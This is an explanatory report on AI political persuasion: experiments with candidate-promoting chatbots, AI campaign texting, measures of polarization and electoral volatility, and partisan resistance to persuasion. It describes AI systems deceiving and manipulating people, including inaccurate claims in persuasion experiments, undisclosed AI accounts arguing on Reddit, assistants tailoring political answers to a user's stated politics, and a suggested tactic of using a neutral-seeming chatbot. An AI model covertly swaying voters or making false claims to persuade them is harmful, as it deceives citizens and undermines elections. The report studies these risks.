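# Which electorates are most vulnerable to AI persuasion, and how polarization changes the answer

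## What does it mean for an electorate to be vulnerable to AI persuasion?

Researchers ran much the same experiment before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Voters rated the candidates, chatted with an AI system that argued for one of them, and rated them again. The conversation shifted Canadians' and Poles' ratings about three times as much as Americans', according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

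The gap suggests that electorates differ in how far AI can move them. Possible reasons include how attached voters feel to parties, how much they dislike rival parties, and whether the same parties are on the ballot every time. "Vulnerable" can mean either that AI can shift voters' views or that it can change an election result. An electorate may be vulnerable in one sense and fairly safe in the other, since a shift of a few points on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily change an election.

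In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" to mean changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation deceives them instead. Experiments blur this distinction because AI systems make both true and false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rated 19% of the AI's claims as mostly inaccurate in British experiments with almost 77,000 participants. Researchers measure the persuasion effect, which is the average change in opinion or vote intention that a message or conversation causes, compared with a stated baseline. In the British experiments, the baseline was a group that had no persuasive conversation.

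Party identity is a lasting sense of belonging to a party. Someone can vote for a party once without it, out of anger at the government or because they like the candidate. People who have a party identity often rely on party cues, meaning that they let the position of their party or its leader guide their own opinion.

Polarization can be affective or ideological. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards rival parties. Ideological polarization is how far apart parties or voters stand on policy. A country can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, two camps may agree on most of the budget and still detest each other. Party-system stability is the extent to which the same parties compete, with similar support, from one election to the next. Where it is low, electoral volatility (the net share of the vote that changes parties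 between two elections) is usually high.

### What an AI campaign could change

Changing a vote is worth the most to a campaign. In a two-candidate race, a voter who switches sides moves the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. Mobilizing a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home moves it by one, as does discouraging an opponent from voting. Weakening trust in the result moves no votes, but it does harm after polling day if the losing side refuses to accept the count.

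Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns changes in preferences. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the chatbots in the US experiment did more to win over voters who had preferred the other candidate than to mobilize existing supporters. Getting people to act may be a different skill. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 participants, in which AI systems asked people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Petition signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. A chatbot's record at changing opinions is therefore a poor guide to its possible effect on turnout. Rating two candidates before and after a conversation also doesn't measure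 trust in the vote count, so an electorate that seems resistant by that measure could still be vulnerable to a campaign alleging fraud.

### Four routes to the voter

The experiments tested the most direct form of AI persuasion, a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. American campaigns now use such chatbots by text message. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a human nearly always writes the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten texts or more. By those figures, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 of the people contacted have an exchange that long. The practice was still spreading before the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic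 candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but uses the chatbots.

AI also writes material that voters read or watch without replying. Campaign consultants use it for speech drafts and social media statements, according to Deseret News (2026). This material can reach a large audience more easily because nobody has to agree to a chat, but each contact persuades less. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 52% further. The message alone still moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, among people paid to read it.

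A third possibility is a network of automated accounts posing as ordinary people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of AI agents that work together and mimic human social behavior. Unlike a single chatbot, such a network can make an opinion look common, and the voter may never learn that a campaign is behind it. Undisclosed AI accounts have already argued with the public on a small scale, in an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The experiment ended early, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the accounts used.

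Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and a chatbot whose answers lean one way can shift their views even if no campaign is involved and no one has told it to persuade. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that Democrats who used a conservative-leaning model became more favorable to conservative positions, and Republicans who used a liberal-leaning model became less favorable to them. Only about 6% of participants had asked the model for its opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that opinions shifted in spoken conversations even when the AI had no explicit instructions to persuade.

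An assistant's political lean may also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sent the same questions to several assistants from scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. OpenAI's GPT accommodated all users. xAI's Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Google's Gemma refused to take positions with almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude refused most users and engaged conservatives more often, without accommodating them. An assistant that agrees with everybody would probably change few votes on balance, though it might make both camps more certain of their views.

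### From one conversation to an election

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to AI and object that most research has studied only the second step, by paying people to sit through the message. Two more things stand between a persuaded person and a changed result, time and the other side's campaign. Put together:

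**net vote shift = reach × effect per person reached × persistence × the part not cancelled by opposing messages**

Reach is the share of the electorate that meets the message and attends to it. The effect per person reached is the persuasion effect among those people, measured in votes. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains when people vote weeks later, and it can be small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. The last term accounts for the rival campaign, which may have its own chatbots, and turns negative if the rival's messages have a larger effect.

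A hypothetical campaign reaches 10% of voters and persuades 5% of them. If 40% of those voters stay persuaded until polling day, and the campaign loses half of that 40% to the other side, it gains 0.1 percentage points.

Multiplying the effect measured in a paid survey by a campaign's reply rate gives a sound estimate of the campaign's effect only if both numbers describe the same people. The estimate will be too high if the voters who answer the campaign's texts hold firmer views than the survey's volunteers, and too low if the campaign manages to find unusually persuadable people.

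Whether persuasion could change an election's result depends on the winning margin as well as the size of the effect. If a trailing candidate gains 0.1 points entirely from the rival, the gap narrows by 0.2 points, so the result reverses only if the gap was smaller than that. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, and note that this can matter a great deal in a close race. An easily persuaded electorate in which one candidate leads by fifteen points may therefore be less vulnerable than an evenly split one that is hard to persuade.

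### What a "point" is

The formula is in terms of votes, but most experiments report something else. In the three-country study, participants placed themselves between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and the headline result is how far they moved on average. That differs from a percentage-point change in vote choice, which is how many more people in every hundred would vote for the candidate.

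The same 3-point shift in the average can reflect different numbers of people changing sides. If everyone moved by 3 points, only those who started just short of the midpoint changed sides, and someone who went from 10 to 13 will vote as before. If three people in a hundred went from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move, 3% switched. If thirty in a hundred went from 20 to 30 and the rest didn't move, nobody switched.

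The wording of the literature makes this easy to miss, since researchers often call movements on a 0–100 opinion scale "percentage points" too. In the three-country study the two measures also happened to land close together. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and about one American respondent in 25 switched their stated vote, as David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand adds that intentions are not votes. Elsewhere the measures come apart. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, AI moved opinion on British policy questions by about 14 points on average, yet 48% of the participants who began opposed to the position ended up supporting it. (Some of them would have drifted across without hearing any argument, so the 48% is not all the AI's doing.)

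The third unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, such as a five-point agreement scale and a 0–100 one. Polarization distorts this comparison, because a more divided electorate can look harder to move simply because its standard deviation is larger. If half the voters are at 0 and half at 100, the standard deviation is 50, and a 3-point shift is 0.06 standard deviations. If most voters are near the middle and the standard deviation is 15, the same shift is 0.2 standard deviations.

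### How polarization might enter

Polarization could push every term in the formula up or down. What follows are hypotheses, some with a little evidence behind them already.

Polarization could either reduce or increase the number of people an AI campaign reaches. People who dislike the other party may ignore its texts, and experiments don't measure this because their participants have already agreed to talk. But a bitter contest also gets people interested in politics, and interested people are more likely to reply.

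Most people would expect polarization to protect voters by reducing the effect of AI persuasion on each person. Strong partisans have party cues to rely on, and they may distrust the messenger. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested distrust on 2,144 Americans, telling some before the chat that ChatGPT might be biased. One version of the warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the party the respondent opposed. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, and voters in a polarized country already hear such warnings. Also, when few voters are near the midpoint, a given shift along the scale moves fewer of them across it.

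Polarization could also make voters easier to persuade. When parties stand far apart on policy, a voter who learns something new about a candidate's plans has more reason to act on it. Someone who loathes one party may also believe any claim against it, so affective polarization would make attack messages more effective even as it keeps voters from switching to the party they dislike. Opposed voters did move in all three countries, which Rand takes as evidence against the common view that partisans ignore unwelcome facts.

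Polarization could make persuasion fade faster if friends and partisan news pull a wavering voter back within days. It could also make persuasion last longer, because a voter who changes camps starts hearing the new camp's cues. Rand says about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, but the British participants had discussed policies and the Americans candidates, so the difference cannot be attributed to polarization.

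Two well-funded and evenly matched camps should cancel out much of each other's persuasion, provided both use AI and voters hear both. People in the industry told Javaid that Republican campaigns have adopted AI faster than Democratic ones, and one Republican strategist thinks this is because Democrats care more about AI's effects on the environment and unions. Where attitudes to AI divide along party lines, one side's chatbots may go unanswered for an election or two. Separate news audiences would have a similar effect, because the people who heard the original claim would not hear the reply.

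Polarization may raise the danger most by narrowing winning margins. In a country with two blocs of nearly equal size and few voters in between, the effects of AI persuasion could be small in every experiment, yet a few thousand votes could still decide elections.

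## How are polarization and party-system stability measured, and where do countries stand?

Researchers measure affective polarization by asking people how much they like each party. The best questions for comparing countries come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES), a project that surveys voters in many countries with the same questions after national elections. Respondents rate each main party from 0 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like), and in most rounds they rate party leaders too. American surveys use a similar "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

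With two parties, researchers subtract one rating from the other. If Democrats give their own party 80 and the Republicans 25, the gap is 55. With more parties, researchers have to make choices. Wagner, in *Affective polarization in Europe*, lists three: whether a voter can have more than one "own" party, whether disliking a large party should count for more than disliking a small one, and whether to include people who don't identify with any party. The last choice matters a great deal for the United States. Wagner reads the literature as showing that American polarization is not unusually high overall but may be particularly strong among Americans who identify with a party.

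### Reiljan's index

Reiljan (2020), in *‘Fear and loathing across party lines’ (also) in Europe*, introduced an index that assigns each voter a single party as their own and weights rival parties by size. Reiljan, Garzia and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of Affective Polarization toward Parties and Leaders across the Democratic World*, applied it to 102 elections in 40 democracies between 1996 and 2019. They used the party each person voted for as that person's own, because few people in some regions identify with any party.

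For each party, the index takes its voters' liking for it, subtracts their liking for each rival, and averages these gaps, weighting each rival by its share of the vote. It then averages the results across all parties, again by vote share:

**affective polarization = Σₙ vₙ × Σₘ≠ₙ (Lₙₙ − Lₙₘ) × vₘ / (1 − vₙ)**

Here vₙ is the vote share of party n, Lₙₙ is how much its voters like it, and Lₙₘ is how much they like rival party m. Dividing by 1 − vₙ makes the rivals' weights add up to one.

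Take three invented parties:

| | Rating of Red (50% of the vote) | Rating of Blue (25%) | Rating of Green (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red voters | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Blue voters | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Green voters | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Red voters like their own party 6 points more than Blue and 2 points more than Green. Blue and Green are the same size, so the average gap is 4. Blue voters have a gap of 6 with Red and 3 with Green, which averages 5 because Red is twice as big as Green and counts twice as much. Green voters have a gap of 3 with Red and 6 with Blue, which averages 4 by the same weighting. The country's score weights each party's average by the party's size, so it is half of 4, plus a quarter of 5, plus a quarter of 4, or 4.25.

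This is close to the average of 4.28 across the 102 real elections. The maximum, 10, would require every voter to rate their own party 10 and every rival 0.

The index measures how voters feel about parties, which isn't quite the same as how they feel about the parties' supporters. Someone can detest a party and get on well with a neighbor who votes for it. Wagner cites Dutch data in which people's ratings of a party and of its supporters correlated at 0.66.

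### What a national average hides

Suppose a voter supports a party with 30% of the vote and rates it 8. The voter rates all the other mainstream parties 6 and one radical party 1. If the radical party has 10% of the vote, it makes up a seventh of the rivals' combined vote. The average gap between the voter's rating of their own party and of its rivals, weighted by vote share, is then only 2.7. A country full of such voters would appear to have little polarization, even though nearly everyone strongly dislikes the same party. If the radical party grows to 25% and nobody's feelings change, the average gap rises to 3.8.

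The Netherlands is the standard example. Its score is among the lowest anywhere, yet mainstream Dutch voters are intensely hostile to the radical right, including Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom. Reiljan found the same pattern elsewhere in north-western Europe, where supporters of many other parties strongly dislike the Sweden Democrats and the Swiss People's Party. An AI campaign arguing for one of these parties would meet far more hostility than the national score suggests.

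The average can also make moving between parties look harder than it is. Wagner reports that voters in many European countries group parties into a few camps by how they feel about them, and that supporters of parties that have governed together feel warmer towards each other even after the coalition ends. A left-wing voter may see several left-wing parties as one side, and would probably switch between them far more readily than cross to the right.

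*A regional perspective to the study of affective polarization* (Bettarelli, 2022) shows that a country's affective polarization score can rise because of sharp changes in a few regions while the others stay the same.

### Which countries are most polarized?

Reiljan and colleagues found that gaps in feelings towards party leaders were widest in Turkey, and most Central and Eastern European countries also ranked very high. The Netherlands, Switzerland, the Nordic countries and Taiwan ranked lowest. The ranking for feelings towards parties is much the same, except that the United States is lower.

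Several other comparisons also place the United States nearer the middle than its reputation suggests. Gidron, Adams and Horne used 76 CSES surveys from 20 Western democracies, conducted between 1996 and 2015, to measure how much the average partisan disliked the other parties. Only a handful of countries had notably less hostility than the United States. Their working paper, *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, reports markedly more hostility in Spain, Greece and France, while Canada and Britain are roughly in the middle, near the American level.

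Affective polarization is very probably higher in Poland than in the United States. Reiljan's 2020 article found that it was notably higher in Central and Eastern Europe and in Southern Europe than in the United States. So if Polish voters moved three times as far as Americans in the AI experiment, it probably wasn't because they disliked rival parties less.

The ranking depends on the survey question, though. MIDEM's *Polarization in Europe* (2023) measured how warmly Europeans felt towards people who shared their opinion on an issue, such as immigration or climate change, and how coldly they felt towards people who didn't. Italy was the most polarized country by this measure, followed by Greece and Hungary, and the Netherlands and Czechia were the least. On immigration alone, Poland was the least polarized country. Poles seem to be more hostile over party than over immigration, which would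 fit a country where two big parties have been rivals for twenty years.

All these rankings rest on few surveys. Reiljan and colleagues cover one to six elections per country, including 2008, 2012 and 2016 for the United States. Mehlhaff, in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, pooled about 3.5 million responses from 35 survey programs and still found long gaps in the data on feeling towards parties. The CSES supplied 178 combinations of country and year, while the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of Europeans, supplied 726 on the simpler question of where people place themselves from left to right. A country's score may therefore reflect a single bitter election or a party system that no longer exists.

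### Affective and ideological polarization don't always go together

The usual measure of ideological polarization is an index by the political scientist Russell Dalton. Voters place each party on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and the index reflects how far apart the parties are, giving larger parties more weight. It is 0 if all the parties are at the same point and 10 if the vote is split evenly between parties at the two ends.

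Reiljan and colleagues found that countries with more ideological polarization also had more affective polarization, or dislike between parties. Each extra point on Dalton's scale was associated with 0.18 more points of affective polarization, after accounting for institutions and quality of government. But Gidron and colleagues found no consistent evidence that wider differences between party elites produce more hostility among voters. In their data, hostility was higher where unemployment and inequality were high, and lower where the political system encourages parties to share power.

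Both teams used the CSES, so the disagreement probably comes from their choice of countries and measures. Neither result justifies using ideology as a proxy for hostility. Reiljan (2020) found that voters in Central and Eastern Europe could be very hostile to rival parties even when the parties were all close to the center.

### The United States has changed most

In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro collected 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies, some going back to the 1960s. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated how much more favorably people who identify with a party feel about their own party than about others. In the United States, this gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

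The table gives the average change per decade in each country.

| Country | Whole period (points per decade) | Since 2000 (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
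| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

The American increase is the largest in the table, and it comes entirely from growing dislike of the other party. Americans' ratings of that party fell by 6.2 points per decade, faster than in any other country. The gap between their ratings of the two parties widened by 5.6 points, so their ratings of their own party must have slipped slightly as well.

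The figures since 2000 deserve less weight. Japan's rests on three surveys, and only the American and German changes are clearly different from zero. Canada's increase of 4.7 points per decade just misses that standard, and it becomes a decrease over the whole period when only the two largest parties are compared. Canadian polarization has probably risen since 2000, but the evidence for the American rise is much stronger.

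Boxell and colleagues studied twelve countries, none of them formerly communist. Reiljan and colleagues studied 40 democracies, including Poland and other formerly communist countries, and found that affective polarization rose by about 0.03 points a year on the ten-point scale, or 0.6 points over twenty years.

The countries where polarization rises fastest are not always the most polarized. The United States had the fastest increase in Boxell and colleagues' data but an ordinary level in the CSES rankings. This is partly because the CSES rankings average over elections back to the 1990s. The rest of the difference is probably because Boxell and colleagues include only people who say they identify with a party, and these are the Americans who feel most strongly.

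### American feeling towards leaders

In most countries, voters feel more strongly about parties than about the people who lead them. Reiljan and colleagues calculated their index for each election from ratings of parties and again from ratings of leaders. It averaged 4.28 for parties and 3.75 for leaders. Leaders also take more of the blame for a defeat. After Britain's 2015 election, Labour voters rated their party 7.11 and its leader, Ed Miliband, 5.36.

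The United States is the only country where leaders divide voters significantly more than parties do. In 2016 its ratio of leader to party polarization was 1.13, the highest of all 102 elections. Donald Trump is the obvious reason, but Republicans were also significantly more hostile to Hillary Clinton than to the Democratic Party. Mexico and Peru, which also elect powerful presidents, were the only other countries whose average ratio was above 1.

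This affects how to read the AI experiments. The three-country study asked people to rate candidates, so ratings of leaders are the better guide to how firmly participants held their views beforehand. The United States is well above average on that measure, but most of Central and Eastern Europe also ranks very high, so it doesn't readily explain the small American effect.

### How many people identify with a party?

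The CSES asks respondents whether they feel close to any particular party. Those who say no may get a follow-up question about whether they feel a little closer to one party than to the others, and researchers call people who name a party only at that point "leaners". Reiljan and colleagues count only those who said yes to the first question.

Party identity has declined in many Western democracies and is very low in parts of Central and Eastern Europe. Reiljan and colleagues treat the United States as an exception, where it has grown stronger over recent decades. More than four in ten Americans now call themselves independents, but most of those lean towards one party when asked again. Counting these leaners as partisans reduces the share of Americans without a party from a large minority to very few.

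Countries where more people identify with a party also tend to be more polarized. In Reiljan and colleagues' data, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of identifiers was associated with a score about 0.15 points higher on the polarization index. The exception is Central and Eastern Europe, where few people identify with a party but hostility is high. Many people there seem to strongly dislike one party without identifying with another.

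### The Pedersen index

The Danish political scientist Mogens Pedersen proposed the standard measure of electoral volatility in 1979. It is half the sum of the changes in every party's vote share, ignoring plus and minus signs:

**volatility = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(old)|**

Suppose three parties win 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote. At the next election they win 30%, 35% and 20%, and a new party wins 15%. The changes are 10, 0, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 30. Volatility is half that sum, or 15, because every point one party gains is a point another loses. It therefore equals the total gained by the parties whose share rose.

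The index counts only net movement. If a million people switch from the left to the right and a million switch the other way, the index is zero. It can also rise without anyone changing their mind if different people turn out to vote. A low score therefore shows that the overall result was stable, but many individual voters may still have switched.

Emanuele (2024), in *Dataset of Electoral Volatility and its internal components in Western Europe (1945-2015)*, splits volatility into regeneration and alteration. Regeneration comes from parties entering or leaving the system, which he defines as crossing 1% of the national vote. Alteration comes from votes moving between existing parties. In the invented election above, each accounts for 7.5 points. France's National Front went from 0.2% in 1981 to 9.8% in 1986, so it alone added 4.8 points of regeneration.

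The score can depend heavily on which parties are counted as new. Emanuele compares a merged party's vote with the combined vote of the parties that formed it, and treats a formal split as a continuation of the original party. He counts a party founded by a departing politician as new. He describes these rules as conservative, meaning that they tend to understate how much voters moved.

Poland's measured volatility in 2023 depends heavily on how the Third Way is counted. This alliance between the old Polish People's Party and a new party, Poland 2050, won 14.4% of the vote. Volatility is about 12 if the alliance is compared with the People's Party, which won 8.6% in 2019, and about 21 if it is treated as entirely new.

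### Volatility in Western and Eastern Europe

In *Does the Iron Curtain Still Exist?*, Emanuele, Chiaramonte and Soare (2018) studied 31 party systems since 1990 and found that Western and post-communist Europe were converging, mainly because the West had become less stable. Political scientists had long described Western European party systems as stable and post-communist ones as chaotic, with new parties constantly appearing. A gap remained in the 2019 European Parliament elections, when average volatility was 20.7 in Western Europe and 28.2 in Central and Eastern Europe, though voters tend to experiment more in those elections than in national ones.

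A country's region is now a poor guide to its electoral volatility. Kolev (2025), in *The Volatility Loop*, compiled volatility averages from existing datasets. Hungary (2006–2018) and Croatia (2007–2020) both averaged about 16, the same as Germany (2009–2021) and below France at 22 (2007–2024). Slovakia averaged 26 and Italy 27. Britain averaged 15 between 2010 and 2024, but in 2024 the Conservatives alone lost 20 points.

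Bulgaria held seven parliamentary elections between April 2021 and October 2024, as one new party after another rose and then collapsed. Kolev calculates a volatility of 74.47 between the 2017 and April 2021 elections. That figure can't be right, because three established parties won at least 26%, 15% and 9% of the vote in both elections, so the index can't be much above 50. Kolev probably summed the changes without halving them, which would make the true score about 37. Kolev's scores for the later elections, which range from 17 to 37, need the same caution. Even 37 would be exceptional, at more than double the German average.

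Romania looked more stable, with volatility averaging 19 between 2008 and 2020. In the parliamentary election of December 2024, held five days before the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, the combined vote share of the two largest parties of 2020 fell from 54% to 35%. Those losses alone mean volatility was at least 19. Two parties founded since 2020 together took about 14% of the vote.

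The two North American countries in the AI experiment differ widely in volatility. In the United States, it was about 3 between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. In Canada, it was about 19 between the 2021 and 2025 elections, because the New Democratic Party lost almost two-thirds of its support while the Liberals and Conservatives both gained support. Canada has had the same main parties for decades, so this was almost all alteration.

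### Two separate dimensions

The table sorts countries by affective polarization and by volatility. The volatility scores for Hungary, Slovakia and France are Kolev's averages. The others come from the official results of the elections shown, with the Bulgarian figure corrected as above.

| Affective polarization | Volatility below 18 | Volatility of 18 or more |
|---|---|---|
| High | Poland 2019–2023 (12), Hungary 2006–2018 (16) | France 2007–2024 (22), Slovakia 2006–2020 (26), Bulgaria 2017–2021 (about 37) |
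| Middling | United States 2020–2024 (3) | Canada 2021–2025 (19), Britain 2019–2024 (over 20) |
| Low | Switzerland 2019–2023 (5) | Netherlands 2021–2023 (over 25) |

Every combination of high or low polarization and stable or unstable elections occurs in at least one country, so knowing how much a country's voters dislike rival parties doesn't help much in judging how stable its elections are. Dutch voters, for example, have mild feelings about most parties and switch between them in large numbers. In the 2023 election, New Social Contract, a party only a few months old, won 13% of the vote, and the Party for Freedom more than doubled its share.

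The boundaries are rough, and Poland moves to the right-hand column if the Third Way counts as new. The American score is clear. Two parties win nearly all the votes, so the United States has by far the most settled results of the three countries in the AI experiment. It is also where the conversations moved people least.

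## Does a strong party identity make a voter harder to persuade?

A strong party identity probably makes a voter a little harder to persuade, but less than many political scientists have assumed. In survey experiments, committed Democrats and Republicans move towards arguments from the other side, even when they know that their own leader disagrees. Real campaigns persuade very few people to switch candidates in a general election, but the candidates' fame may explain this just as well as party loyalty. This matters when comparing countries, because a loyal electorate could still be persuaded about a candidate it barely knows.

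### Why partisans might resist

Partisans can quickly dismiss an unwelcome argument by reasoning that if their party opposes something, there is probably something wrong with it. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that party cues, or information about where a party stands, shift opinions on policy. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* describes one by Hill and Huber (2019), in which people who were told how the parties had divided in a vote in Congress moved their own positions closer to those of their party's politicians.

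Motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion one would like to reach when an impartial person might reach another, could make partisans resist even a good argument. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge made the idea central to political science with a 2006 article, which Coppock (2019) examines at length in *Persuasion in Parallel*. In one of their studies, students rated four arguments for gun control and four against. They thought the arguments they already agreed with were stronger, and they spent longer on the others, mostly finding fault. In another study, students chose what to read from the Republican Party, the National Rifle Association, the Democratic Party and Citizens Against Handguns, and tended to pick the side they were already on. Taber and Lodge concluded that the students' views had become more extreme. When an argument pushes people further from the position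 it supports, political scientists call it backlash. If backlash were common, a chatbot arguing with loyal partisans could reduce support for its own side.

Zaller's two-step model predicts that people who pay a moderate amount of attention to politics are the easiest to persuade. People who ignore politics rarely receive the message. Those who follow politics closely do receive it, but they know enough to recognize that it comes from the other side, and reject it. The invented figures below show how the two steps combine.

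| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if they receive it | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

In the last step of the receive–accept–sample model, people answer a pollster's question from whichever considerations come to mind at that moment. This would explain why many persuasion effects fade, since an argument heard this morning is easier to recall today than next month.

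*Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* notes that when party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Democrats and Republicans tend to differ more than less-educated ones do, which fits the model well. The model also implies that paid experiments exaggerate the vulnerability of inattentive people most. If everyone in the table received the message, the share of the low-attention group persuaded would rise from 6% to 60%.

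### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock argues that persuasion happens "in parallel", meaning that the same information moves people on opposite sides in the same direction and by about the same amount, even though they start far apart. In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues gave some participants a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, called for a flat income tax. The participants were about 1,000 Americans recruited online and a separate sample of policy professionals, such as Washington staffers and journalists. Among those who didn't read the article, Democrats and Republicans were more than a point apart on a seven-point scale in the online sample and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. The article moved members of both parties by between half a point and a full point in both samples.

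Coppock finds the same pattern across many experiments. An article or video typically moves opinion by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of that change remains after ten days. None of the experiments produced backlash.

Coppock sees a serious flaw in Taber and Lodge's evidence for backlash. Taber and Lodge let students choose what to read, so those who favored gun control mostly read arguments for it and those who opposed it mostly read arguments against. If everyone moved towards what they had read, the two groups would move further apart even if no one reacted against an argument. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) avoided this problem by randomly varying how much unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people towards the information.

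Coppock accepts that people dislike arguments they disagree with and judge them harshly, but doesn't think this proves motivated reasoning. A climate skeptic might think that only 5% of studies are good, that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that the climate is warming, and that a bad one has a 95% chance. By the rules of probability, this person should conclude that a study finding warming has about a 0.05% chance of being good, while a study finding no warming has a 51% chance. The skeptic's starting beliefs are badly wrong, but the reasoning from them is sound and doesn't involve any wish to protect a political identity.

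The lack of backlash doesn't show that partisans are as persuadable as everyone else. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book by five political scientists, Andrew Little says that motivated reasoning would often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. John Sides asks what to make of cases in which one party's supporters move two or three times as far as the other's. This question matters more here because the AI experiment found a threefold difference between Americans and both Canadians and Poles. Sides also points out that opinion outside experiments often doesn't move in parallel. On abortion, for example, Democrats and Republicans had nearly the same views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved far apart. This could be because partisans hear different arguments, or because people changed parties to fit their views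 on abortion, so it doesn't show that they respond differently to the same argument.

### How far should one message move a voter?

A simple formula makes the disagreement more exact:

**new view = old view + w × (message − old view)**

Views are positions on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is the weight a voter gives to the position a message argues for. A voter at 20 who hears a case for 80 moves by w times the 60-point distance, which is 3 points if w is 0.05 and 9 points if w is 0.15. A threefold difference in movement between two countries could therefore come from a difference in w that nobody would notice in conversation, since voters at 23 and 29 both still firmly disagree with the message.

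In the standard statistical version of this formula, w depends on how much information the voter already has. Suppose a conversation supplies five new facts, and the voter weighs every fact equally. If the voter's old view rests on 95 facts, the new ones are 5 out of 100 and w is 0.05. If it rests on 28 facts, they are 5 out of 33 and w is about 0.15.

Party identity could lower w by making the voter's existing view firmer. A loyal partisan has usually spent years hearing good things about one party and bad things about the other, so a few more facts count for little. It could also lower w by making the voter distrust whoever is speaking. In that case the same facts would count for more if they came from someone else. The two explanations predict different results:

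| Test | If firm views lower w | If distrust lowers w |
|---|---|---|
| The same argument from an unnamed source | Works no better | Works better |
| Praise for the voter's own candidate, from the voter's own party | Has little effect | Has a normal effect |
| An argument about a new candidate or issue | Works well | Still fails if it comes from the other side |

If strong partisans are hard to persuade mainly because they distrust the source, a campaign could get around this by using a chatbot that looks neutral. If the main reason is that their views are firm, hiding the source won't help, and the campaign would do better to choose issues voters haven't made up their minds about.

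The formula doesn't quite match persuasion in parallel. If everyone has the same w, people who start furthest from the message move furthest, so the two camps should gradually converge. Diana Mutz, another of the book's critics, notes that parallel movement would never bring them together. Coppock recounts an older dispute on this point. Bartels argued in 2002 that partisans who don't converge after seeing the same evidence must be biased. Bullock replied in 2009 that unbiased people need to converge only if what they are judging stays the same, and parties change all the time.

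### Arguments against the voter's own leader

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether knowing a party leader's position makes supporters less receptive to opposing arguments. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Participants each gave their opinion on 5 of 24 policy issues, using a seven-point scale. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. The researchers wrote or collected 48 messages.

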